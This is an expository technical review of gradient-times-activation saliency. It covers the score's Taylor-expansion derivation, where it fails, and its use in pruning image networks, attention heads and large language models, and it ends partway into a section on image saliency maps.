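# Gradient-times-activation saliency: what it measures, where it fails, and its use as a training target

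## What the score measures

Gradient-times-activation saliency estimates how much each part of a neural network contributes to a result the network has computed. It multiplies the part's activation (a number inside the network) by its gradient (the rate at which the result would change if the activation changed). The product estimates how much the result would change if that part were switched off, and takes less computation than switching it off and running the network again. Engineers use the score to decide which parts of a network they can delete. Researchers who study trained networks use it to find which pixels contributed to an image classifier's decision, or which components of a language model contribute to some behaviour. When the part is an input, such as a pixel, the method is usually called gradient times input.

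### Activations, gradients and the backward pass

A neural network takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the results, usually adds another constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the totals. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The network's final outputs are the logits, one raw score for each possible answer. Given the correct answer, one can also compute a loss, a number that is lower when the output fits that answer better.

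A forward pass runs this arithmetic from input to output. The gradient is the slope of the final number with respect to an earlier one. If the gradient of a logit with respect to some activation is 4, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.04. The backward pass computes these slopes one layer at a time, starting at the output. It uses the chain rule, multiplying the slopes along each path and adding up the products. Each layer reuses the slopes of the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation and weight, and takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes. Saliency methods use the same gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, but they leave the weights unchanged.

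A "unit" here is whatever receives a score. It may be a single neuron, a feature map (the grid of activations that one filter in an image network produces) or an attention head (one of the parallel mechanisms that move information between words in a transformer, the design behind language models).

### From ablation to a one-pass estimate

The direct way to measure a unit's contribution is to ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero, recomputing the rest of the network and measuring how much the chosen output or loss changes. If F is that output or loss as a function of the unit's activation a, the ablation effect is F(a) − F(0), which is positive if the unit increased F. Zero is the baseline, the value to which the unit's actual activation is compared.

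Ablation is accurate by definition, but slow. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, call it the "oracle" criterion and note that it requires one evaluation on the training data for every unit still in the network. VGG-16, the image classifier in their experiments, has 4,224 feature maps. Ablating single weights takes far more evaluations. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, count one forward pass over the dataset per weight, plus one for the intact network, which usually means millions of passes.

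A first-order Taylor expansion avoids the repetition. It replaces a curve near some point with the straight line that touches the curve there. Start at the unit's actual value a and follow that line back to zero:

F(0) ≈ F(a) − a · dF/da

Rearranged, this gives

F(a) − F(0) ≈ a · dF/da

The left side is the ablation effect and the right side is the gradient-times-activation score. One forward pass gives every a and one backward pass gives every dF/da, so two passes are enough to estimate the ablation effect of every unit.

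The linear approximation leaves out a remainder equal to a²/2 times the second derivative of F at some point between 0 and a. Molchanov and colleagues write this term down and then drop it, mostly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to keep it small. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because although a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink, reducing a unit's activation to zero can push later ReLUs across their kinks, where the slope changes abruptly.

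Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the ablation effect of an input exactly equals the input times its *average* gradient as it moves from zero to its actual value, with the other inputs fixed. The same holds for any unit. The score therefore differs from the effect only in using the gradient at the unit's actual value, a, instead of the average gradient between 0 and a. The two are guaranteed to be equal when F is a straight-line function of the unit over that range, even if the line has a constant offset. They differ greatly under saturation, where F has gone flat before the unit reaches a.

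### Why the product, and not either factor

The gradient alone measures sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow over ten years into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂ ends up with $115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final total came from x₁. Working out what would be lost by removing a part requires these products.

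The activation alone measures magnitude, and a large activation may have no effect on the output. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the working parts of language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a later layer can cancel a strongly active feature. They treat ranking by size only as a first screening. In the extreme case, a neuron has an activation of 50 but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its gradient is then zero, so its score is correctly zero too.

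Another advantage of the product is that it doesn't depend on a neuron's scale. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. It halves the neuron's gradient, so the product stays the same, but a ranking by activation or gradient alone would change.

### Two units that interact

A network might have two units, a and b, and the output y = 3a + ab. On an input where a = 2 and b = 1, y = 6 + 2 = 8.

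The gradient with respect to a is 3 + b = 4, so the score of a is 2 × 4 = 8. The gradient with respect to b is a = 2, so the score of b is 1 × 2 = 2. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 8 to 0, and setting b to zero lowers it from 8 to 6. These ablation effects, 8 and 2, match the scores exactly because y is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

The scores sum to 10, but the output is only 8. The extra 2 comes from the term ab, which is counted twice because removing either unit eliminates all of it. The two individual ablation effects also sum to 10, while removing both units at once changes the output by 8. The score correctly estimates the effect of removing one unit while everything else stays fixed, but these effects need not sum to the output.

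Interactions between units matter when several units are removed based on their individual scores, as in pruning. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input and several related methods predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. A single number per input cannot record interactions. In their tests, a shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost as if each word contributed independently, and all the methods they compared agreed on it. Deeper networks are not guaranteed to behave this way.

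### When the scores add up to the output

Many users would still like the scores to sum to the output, so that each can be treated as a share of it. This property is called completeness. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that gradient times input is complete only when the model is linear, but this condition is stricter than necessary.

Whether the scores sum to the output depends on homogeneity. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number α multiplies its output by αᵏ. By Euler's theorem, multiplying each input of such a function by its gradient and adding the results gives k times the output. (Differentiating F(αx) = αᵏF(x) with respect to α and setting α = 1 proves this.) When k = 1, the scores sum to the output. In the two-unit example, the term 3a has degree 1 and contributes its value, 6, once,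 while the term ab has degree 2 and contributes its value, 2, twice, so the scores sum to 10.

A ReLU network without biases is far from linear, but it is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling the input doubles every total inside the network and the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this to show that the output of such a network equals the sum of its gradient-times-input scores. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build networks to have this property. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve homogeneity, so removing the bias from every layer is enough. They report that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application areas they tried. In these networks the score also equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline,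 a method that takes more compute because it averages the gradient along a path.

When a network has biases, the scores no longer sum to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the difference is made up by each bias multiplied by its own gradient. For example, ReLU(a − 1) at a = 3 has an output of 2 and a gradient of 1, so the score is 3. The bias of −1 also has a gradient of 1, so it contributes −1, and 3 − 1 = 2. The gap can be large in practice because batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations using stored averages, acts as a hidden bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Even without biases, the theorem would not cover transformers, because the softmax function in their attention heads is not homogeneous.

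Scores can sum to the output even when one of them is wrong. Let the output be ReLU(a − b), with a = 3 and b = 2. There is no bias, so the scores, 3 and −2, sum to the output, 1. But setting a to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0, so the ablation effect of a is 1, a third of its score. The example y = 3a + ab showed the reverse, with every individual score right and the total wrong. We therefore learn little about whether each score equals its unit's ablation effect by checking that the scores sum to the output, and vice versa.

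Homogeneity also makes scores harder to compare across layers. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that when the score is each weight times its gradient, the scores have the same total in every layer of a fully connected ReLU network without biases. If F is the loss, this total is still equal across layers, but it does not equal the loss. A layer with 10,000 weights therefore has an average score one hundredth of that in a layer with 100 weights, whatever the two layers do, so a low score in a wide layer is partly due to its width.

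*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on a smooth enough model, any method for dividing an output among the inputs that satisfies completeness and two other standard requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes when the model is linear. In that sense, the more elaborate methods add a correction to gradient times input.

### The same score as the derivative of a gate

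Many papers get the score by differentiating F with respect to a gate, a number g that multiplies the unit's activation, so that the network uses g · a in place of a. Setting g to 1 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the unit. By the chain rule, the derivative of F with respect to g is a times the gradient of F at the point g · a. At g = 1 this equals a · dF/da, which is the gradient-times-activation score.

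Lee and colleagues attach such a gate to every weight and describe its derivative as an infinitesimal version of removal. They warn against confusing this derivative with the ordinary gradient of the weight, which measures the response to *adding* a small amount, whereas the gate's derivative measures the response to a small change in proportion. The score can be read as a hundred times the fall in F when the unit is turned down by one percent. In the two-unit example, lowering a from 2 to 1.98 lowers y from 8 to 7.92, and a hundred times 0.08 is 8. Ablation turns the unit down by the full hundred percent, so the score estimates its effect well if F falls at about the same rate over the remaining ninety-nine percent.

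Gates are convenient when a unit consists of many numbers. An attention head outputs a vector for each word, and Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, place one gate on the head's entire output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to that gate is the sum of each number in the output multiplied by its own gradient. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same formula for heads but notes that, because only the head's output enters into it, a head that concentrates on a few words and one that spreads its attention over many can receive similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

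### How published versions differ

Papers that use the gradient-times-activation score often compute it in different ways. Some of these differences are matters of convenience, and others change what the score estimates.

The target F can be a logit, the loss or something inside the network. With a logit, the score measures a unit's support for one particular output and can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The loss requires the correct answer, and the score then also reflects the unit's effect on competing answers. A positive score marks a unit that helps the chosen answer if F is a logit, but one that does harm if F is the loss, as *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) explains for gates on attention heads. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) replaces the loss with the activation of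 a chosen filter to find the earlier parts of an image network that produce it.

The baseline is the value that counts as "absent". It is zero by default, which is not always sensible. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero even if its blackness identifies the object. With a baseline a₀, the score is (a − a₀) · dF/da. For whole inputs, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image or an all-zero word vector; Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Inside a language model, the baseline may be the unit's value on another sentence, as in attribution patching. The choice of baseline can change how the units rank. Suppose that in y = 3a + ab the average value of a is 1.5 and the average of b is 0. With these averages as baselines, the score of a drops from 8 to (2 − 1.5) × 4 = 2, the same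 as the score of b.

A signed score separates units that raise F from units that lower it. When pruning by the loss, Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy by ranking units on absolute values than by first removing the units that raise the loss. They suggest this is because the gradient of the loss averages out near zero in a trained network, so the signed mean carries little information, while the mean absolute value still reflects how much the product varies between examples. Lee and colleagues, who score networks before any training, use absolute values because training can use a weight that has a large effect in either direction.

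The order of summing and taking absolute values changes the score. Suppose a feature map has two positions, and the products there are +5 and −3 on one image and −4 and +2 on another. Summing everything with its sign gives 0. Summing over positions, taking the absolute value for each image, and then averaging gives 2. Taking the absolute value of each product before summing gives totals of 8 and 6, with an average of 7. The 2 is the estimated size of the change in F on a typical image if the whole map is ablated, since ablation removes both positions together. The 7 is an upper limit on that first-order estimate and corresponds to no single ablation. The 0 estimates the change in the average of F, in which the two images cancel. Michel and colleagues called the absolute value for each example "crucial" for this reason.

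| Version | Unit | F | Where the absolute value comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | input | output for one class | nowhere; scores keep their sign |
| Molchanov and colleagues | feature map | loss | after averaging over positions, before averaging over examples |
| Michel and colleagues | attention head | loss | after summing over the head's output, before averaging over examples |
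| Lee and colleagues | single weight | loss | after averaging over a batch of examples |
| Hamblin and colleagues | filter kernel | a chosen filter's activation | at each position, before any summing |

A weight times its gradient estimates the effect of deleting one connection, by the same Taylor argument, and Hamblin and colleagues note that the two criteria are one formula applied to different objects. In a fully connected layer, a neuron's score on a single example is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections. If a neuron with activation a feeds into a later sum z through a weight w, the score of that weight is w · a · dF/dz, and adding this up over all the neuron's outgoing weights gives a · dF/da, the neuron's own score. The equality requires signed scores. When scores are ranked by absolute value, a neuron with two strong connections whose scores have opposite signs can score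 near zero while both connections rank near the top.

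## Pruning feature maps and attention heads

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network so that it needs less memory and runs faster. It was the first use of the gradient-times-activation score. Most pruning is static, meaning that it removes a unit for every input, whereas contextual sparsity skips different units for each input. Static pruning therefore needs one score per unit, averaged over many examples, but signed scores tend to cancel to near zero over a training set. It also deletes many units based on these scores, and scores that are right for each unit alone can be badly wrong for a group.

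### Relevance and Optimal Brain Damage

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They estimated relevance by the negative derivative of the error with respect to a gate on each unit, which is the gate form of the gradient-times-activation score. The derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so they kept a running average that weighted the old value by 0.8 and the new one by 0.2.

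In one of their tests, the first of four inputs alone determined the correct answer, and the second and third only correlated with it. Training still gave the second input a sizeable weight, 1.23 against 3.15 for the first, so it would have seemed somewhat important if inputs were ranked by weight. Ablation gave the first input a relevance of 5.36 and the others almost none. The gradient estimate also singled out the first input, but put its relevance at 0.46, less than a tenth of the measured value. Saturation probably caused this underestimate, because the output unit used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends, and a well-trained network operates near those ends. The error did not harm pruning, which depends only on the order of the scores.

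The choice of error function could make even the ranking of units wrong. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units to respond when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four of its inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception, which covers one of the sixteen possible inputs. With the usual squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as an output approaches its target, and the network always learned the exception last, so the exception's single input dominated the gradients. With the absolute error, whose slope stays the same however small the error gets, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

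A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla dropped the first-order term in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They pruned single weights, and only after training had converged. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient with respect to every weight is zero, so weight times gradient is also zero and cannot be used to rank the weights. They used the curvature instead. If h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight u, deleting the weight raises the loss by about hu²/2. A second backward pass, which is similar to the ordinary one and takes about as much computation, gives h for every weight. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also used the second derivatives for pairs of weights, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

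Le Cun and colleagues' objection also applies to whole neurons, because a neuron's signed score is the sum of its outgoing weights' scores. At a minimum of the training loss, each weight's score averages zero over the training set, so the neuron's score does too, however much the network depends on that neuron.

### The mean absolute score

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues brought the first-order term back with a small change: they take the absolute value for each image, after averaging the products over the map's M positions:

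score = average over images of | (1/M) Σ a · dL/da |

Their answer to Optimal Brain Damage rests on how much the signed score, which they call y, varies from image to image. If y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of |y| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. A map that would raise the loss by 0.5 on half the images and lower it by 0.5 on the rest gets a score of 0.5, and a map with effects of ±0.01 gets 0.01, although both average to zero with their signs. (The paper describes the mean absolute score as proportional to the variance. It is proportional to the standard deviation, which ranks the maps in the same order.)

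This answers the objection that the score is always zero, but it does not explain why the spread of y should predict how removing a map changes the *average* loss. In 2016, the support for that was empirical.

The raw scores also need rescaling before comparing maps from different layers. The first-order estimate of a map's effect is the sum of the products over its positions. Averaging them instead preserves the ranking within a layer, where all maps have the same number of positions, but distorts comparisons between layers. The maps of VGG-16 shrink from 224 × 224 positions in the first layer to 14 × 14 in the last, so averaging divides the first layer's estimates by 50,176 and the last layer's by 196. Molchanov and colleagues correct for differences in scale by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. This puts the layers on one scale, but it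 also erases any real difference in how much the layers matter.

The full procedure first fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on data for the task of interest. It then repeatedly removes the single map with the lowest score, trains the remaining network for a few more steps and updates the scores. The main experiment used 30 training steps between removals, with 32 images per step. An optional penalty lowers the scores of maps that take a lot of computation, so that they are removed earlier.

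### How well the score matched ablation

Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to classify the 200 bird species in the Birds-200 dataset, then ablated each feature map in turn. They ranked the maps by the absolute change in the training loss and compared this "oracle" ranking with rankings from criteria that take less compute. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation.

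| Criterion | Within each layer (average) | All layers, raw | All layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The score was nearly useless for comparing layers without normalisation, but beat every alternative with it. Agreement was highest in the first layer, at 0.95, and fell to 0.54 in the eighth. The network had almost memorised its training images, with a loss of 0.0046, so the few images it still fitted badly probably contributed much of each score, as the exception did in Mozer and Smolensky's network.

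The normalised score did not have this advantage on every network. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on ImageNet, its correlation was only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.67 for the size of the weights, both without normalisation.

In the paper's implementation, Optimal Brain Damage was 30 times slower than the first-order score at estimating saliency and three times slower over the whole pruning loop. According to the paper, a different implementation might be only 50 percent slower, as the method's inventors had said, so the factor of 30 partly reflects how awkward second derivatives were to compute in 2016 software.

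On Birds-200, pruning by the score gave the highest accuracy at almost every network size. Optimal Brain Damage came close at equal numbers of parameters, but did much worse at equal amounts of computation. Other networks also shrank a good deal with little loss of accuracy. The accuracy of an AlexNet that recognised flowers fell from 80.1 to 79.8 percent when pruning left 41 percent of its feature maps.

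Accuracy after pruning is a weak test of a score, however, because fine-tuning repairs much of the damage. When Molchanov and colleagues cut the computation of an ImageNet VGG-16 by nearly two thirds, its accuracy fell from 89.3 to 83 percent, and fine-tuning brought it back to 87. With AlexNet on ImageNet, deleting maps at random gave an accuracy within four points of that from deleting them by score, at equal amounts of computation.

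Differences between pruning criteria are clearer without retraining. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, compared the first-order score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. With fine-tuning, relevance propagation was competitive with existing criteria or better. Without fine-tuning, and with few examples of the new task, it clearly outperformed them on all the datasets tested.

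### Squared scores and gates

Normalising by layer stopped working when image networks began to use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) therefore redefined a unit's importance as the *squared* change in loss when the unit is removed, which they estimate by squaring the first-order term. They also measure importance at a gate on the map, or at the weights that produce the map, instead of at the map's activations. These scores need no rescaling between layers.

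Squaring the scores also provides the justification that was missing in 2016. The 2019 paper points out that the average squared score at a gate is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a model's predictions respond to its parameters. For the usual classification loss, and a network whose predicted probabilities are accurate, this entry equals the average second derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. Optimal Brain Damage would predict that closing the gate raises the loss by half that second derivative. So if the network's probabilities are roughly accurate, the average squared score estimates the curvature that Le Cun and colleagues wanted, with little computation.

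The gate's position strongly affected how well the scores matched ablation. In ResNet-18, a network with skip connections, the scores for the first convolution in each block had a rank correlation of 0.96 with ablation when the gate came after batch normalisation, and 0.28 when it came before. The paper concludes only that batch normalisation plays a key role, but a likely reason is that, during training, it divides each map by the map's own standard deviation over the current batch. If a gate before the normalisation scales the map down by one percent, the normalisation scales it back up. The derivative is therefore close to zero, although closing the gate completely would still remove the map.

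With the gates in the better place, the scores correlated closely with ablation results on ImageNet. Over all layers, the rank correlation was 0.965 for ResNet-101, compared with 0.287 for the 2016 score and 0.587 for weight magnitude. For DenseNet-201 it was 0.932, compared with 0.472 for the 2016 score. Removing 30 percent of ResNet-101's parameters and 40 percent of its computation, with fine-tuning, raised its error rate from 22.63 to 22.65 percent.

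These correlations over all layers make the scores look somewhat better than they are, because a criterion can do well overall by separating sensitive layers from insensitive ones while ordering the maps within each layer rather poorly. In VGG11, a network without skip connections, the 2016 score had a correlation of 0.968 over all layers but averaged only 0.581 within them. The 2019 score also did well within layers, averaging 0.974 in VGG11 and 0.870 in ResNet-101.

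### Attention heads, and the trouble with removing many units

Michel and colleagues applied the score to transformers in 2019, keeping the 2016 normalisation by layer. They first removed heads one at a time from an English–French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

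Such effects don't simply add up; if they did, almost all of these heads could be removed. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in order of their scores, quality held until about 20 percent were gone and then dropped sharply. In BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the drop came after about 40 percent.

Suppose two heads each contribute 0.9, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 1.8, so the output is 1. Removing either head lowers the output only to 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0. Individual ablation correctly measures an effect of 0.1 for each head, yet both heads cannot be removed together. The first-order scores are both zero, because the output is flat where the sum is 1.8. Units can also interact in the other direction. If two units contribute a = b = 1 and the loss is (a − b)², removing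 one unit raises the loss from 0 to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0.

To second order, the change in loss from removing a set of units is the sum of a term for each unit and a term for each pair of units. A set of 10 units has 45 pairs and a set of 100 has 4,950, so the pair terms can be negligible for the first few removals and dominate later. Scores for single units, whether estimated or measured, omit the pair terms.

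The earliest evidence comes from Le Cun and colleagues, who predicted the loss of a pruned network by adding up the saliencies of the deleted weights. This assumes that the weights do not interact. In a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits, the predicted loss matched the measured loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 percent. After that, the measured loss rose faster than predicted. They attribute the gap to the interactions between pairs of weights, which the sum ignores, and to higher-order terms, which matter once larger weights are deleted.

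In the 2016 experiments, ranking maps by the absolute value of their effects worked better than ranking them by the signed value, even when Molchanov and colleagues measured the effects exactly by ablation. Interactions between maps also help explain this result. According to Molchanov and colleagues, removing maps with large effects in either direction destabilises the network, so the effects measured at the start no longer hold.

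The usual remedy is to remove a few units, recompute the scores and repeat. In the example with the cap, removing *a* lowers the sum to 0.9, below the cap, and the score of *b* rises from 0 to 0.9. In experiments by Molchanov and colleagues (2019), scores computed once at the start did clearly worse on ResNet-18 than scores updated after each step. On ResNet-101, removing 10,000 units in a single step gave an error rate of 25.3 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 24.6 percent for gradual removal. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues for the same approach with attention heads and recomputes its gradient-based scores after every removal.

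Recomputing the scores does not always help much. Hamblin and colleagues cut image networks down to the parts that produce one chosen filter's activation, and found that a single round of scoring worked about as well as a method that prunes in many small rounds. Removing the least important unit at each step can also still miss a better combination. But when Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination of filters in the first layer of a tiny network in 2019, the best one was not much better than the step-by-step choice as long as few filters were removed.

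Michel and colleagues also found that removing heads in the order of their gradient scores worked better than removing them in the order of their individually measured effects, even though the scores are supposed to approximate those effects. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar result for BERT, where a score based on integrated gradients did much better than the measured change in accuracy and about as well as the first-order score. This is probably because the two orders are based on different quantities. Michel and colleagues measured the signed change in translation quality or accuracy on a test set, and for most heads that change was indistinguishable from noise. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips. The gradient score averages the absolute change in the loss over examples, so it also picks up heads that shift the probabilities without flipping any answers.

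### Large language models

People who prune large language models rarely have the original training data. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, scored the weights of LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion, on ten passages of 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a collection of books. They argue that the first-order term is usable because the passages are not from the training data, so the model is not at a minimum for them and the gradient is not zero. But ten passages from the training data would also give a non-zero gradient, because the gradient vanishes only on average over the whole training set. The score therefore depends partly on which ten passages are used.

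Much of LLM-Pruner's success comes from removing coupled weights together. An attention head has matching slices in several weight matrices, and the program traces these dependencies so that it can remove all the slices as a group. When Ma and colleagues pruned 20 percent of LLaMA-7B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 19 with this grouping and 68,378 without it.

One way to score a group of weights is to add up the absolute value of each weight times its gradient. Another is to add up the signed products within each weight structure and then take the absolute value, which is closer to a true first-order estimate of the effect of removing that structure. In a test with 20 percent pruning and no retraining, the first method gave an average accuracy of 56.7 percent on seven tasks, compared with 63.3 percent for the intact model. The second gave 53.3 percent, hardly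 better than the 52.7 percent from random deletion, and deleting the smallest weights gave 42.7 percent.

Molchanov and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the signed sum over a large set of weights correlates poorly with the set's true importance, because gradients average out towards zero near convergence. But the order reversed on another model, ChatGLM-6B. After 10 percent pruning, the signed version scored 46.2 percent, compared with 47.1 for the intact model. The sum of absolute values scored 36.5, far below the 45.2 for random deletion. First-order theory can't predict which version will work better on a given model.

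The difference also makes published comparisons hard to interpret, because more than one score is called "Taylor". The "Taylor" baseline in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) sums the signed products first, so it differs from the score of the same name that LLM-Pruner made popular.

Second derivatives added little for LLaMA-7B. Ma and colleagues approximated them with squared gradients, which raised accuracy from 56.7 to 56.8 percent, or from 59.2 to 60.1 percent after a short retraining. They recommend the first-order score because it takes much less computation. They report a large loss of accuracy at 50 percent pruning.

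### Where the score stands in 2026

Three years later, LLM-Pruner was still a strong baseline on some models. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer methods, with each method removing the same kinds of units, up to the same number of parameters, without retraining. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on twelve tasks after removing 20, 30 and 40 percent of the parameters. Wanda-sp multiplies the size of weights by the size of the activations they receive. SlimLLM was the strongest of the other earlier methods on most of these tests.

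| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: 20% | 30% | 40% | Mistral-Small-24B: 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCurve | 56.0 | 49.0 | 41.4 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| LLM-Pruner | 54.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 34.0 |
| SlimLLM | 52.1 | 41.8 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 51.7 | 38.3 |
| Wanda-sp | 51.7 | 40.3 | 31.4 | 56.6 | 44.4 | 31.3 |
| Size of weights | 48.1 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 34.0 |
| Random | 46.2 | 39.0 | 33.4 | 57.7 | 47.8 | 34.8 |

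The intact models scored 65.2 and 66.7. On the Llama model, the gradient-based method came second only to the paper's proposed method, trailing it by at most 1.5 points. On the larger Mistral model, it was barely better than random deletion at lower pruning levels and slightly worse by 40 percent. After 20 percent pruning, its perplexity on Mistral was 25.8, compared with 8.7 for random deletion. Success on one model therefore seems to be weak evidence that the method will work on another.

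CoCurve directly accounts for joint removal. It measures damage as the difference between the predicted probabilities of the pruned and intact models. This difference is zero before pruning and cannot be negative, so its first-order term is exactly zero, and the method starts from the second-order terms for single units and pairs. Gong and colleagues estimate these terms by ablating each unit once and recording how the model's logits change. Removing two units together does more damage than the sum of their separate damages if both removals change the logits in similar directions, and less if they change them in opposite directions. After each removal, the method adjusts the remaining units' scores to account for these interactions. When Gong and colleagues deliberately removed units with low individual scores but strong interactions, performance fell in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to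 23.7 points.

This method uses no gradients. Ablating millions of single weights one at a time would be impractical, but Gong and colleagues divide the 8-billion-parameter model into only 768 units, each a head or a block of neurons, which is few enough to ablate each one using forward passes. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise masks each attention head in turn and measures the increase in loss. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies computing and storing gradients as the main overhead of first-order scores for large transformers. The original reason for estimating the effect of ablation instead of measuring it is therefore much weaker for coarse units in a large model.

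To keep noisy gradients from dominating the result, *TriSP* (2026) takes the geometric mean of a gradient-based term and one based on the sizes of weights and activations. The plain first-order score still does better in some comparisons. *MWOP* (2026) splits each attention head of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, into separate paths according to which kind of token attends to which. On a test of locating objects from descriptions, pruning by the first-order score maintained performance at higher levels of pruning than pruning by the amount of attention each path carries.

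Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, tested how long LLM-Pruner's first-order score stays valid as Llama 3 models are pruned. They scored the units, pruned, and scored the remaining units again. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was between 0.95 and 0.98 after 10 percent pruning, but only between 0.69 and 0.77 after 50 percent. The most and least important units mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed rank. This is a problem for heavy pruning in one step, because the cut-off then falls in the middle of the ranking.

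Pruning also degraded the abilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a consistent order. Instruction-following declined first, with its test score falling from 0.74 to 0.41 after 30 percent pruning. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and the ability to predict ordinary text declined last. The saliency score in these experiments estimates the change in next-word prediction loss on a few dozen passages, so pruning with even a perfect estimate would preserve instruction-following only as far as that loss depends on it.

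## Flat and noisy gradients in image classifiers

Pruning averages a unit's score over many examples, and fine-tuning then repairs some of the damage from bad scores. A saliency map explaining a single decision of an image classifier has neither safeguard. Each pixel gets one score from one image, so any fault in the gradient shows up in the map. Researchers soon found that the gradient could be near zero at pixels that mattered and large at pixels that seemed irrelevant.

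### From gradient maps to gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped the gradient alone. They computed the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels, and displayed the result as an image. They justified the method with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight determines its importance. A deep network is roughly linear close to any given image, with the gradient as the weights.

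The maps were good enough to find objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner's error rate was 29.9 percent. Theirs was 46.4 percent, but their network had learned only from image labels. Their entry from the year before had learned from boxes and had an error rate of 50 percent.

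A gradient map shows how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to that output. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, multiplied the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the usual first-order estimate of its contribution. They reported that the resulting maps looked substantially better. Some of that improvement may come from the photograph itself. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that an edge between black and white in the image can create an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

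### Saturation and redundancy

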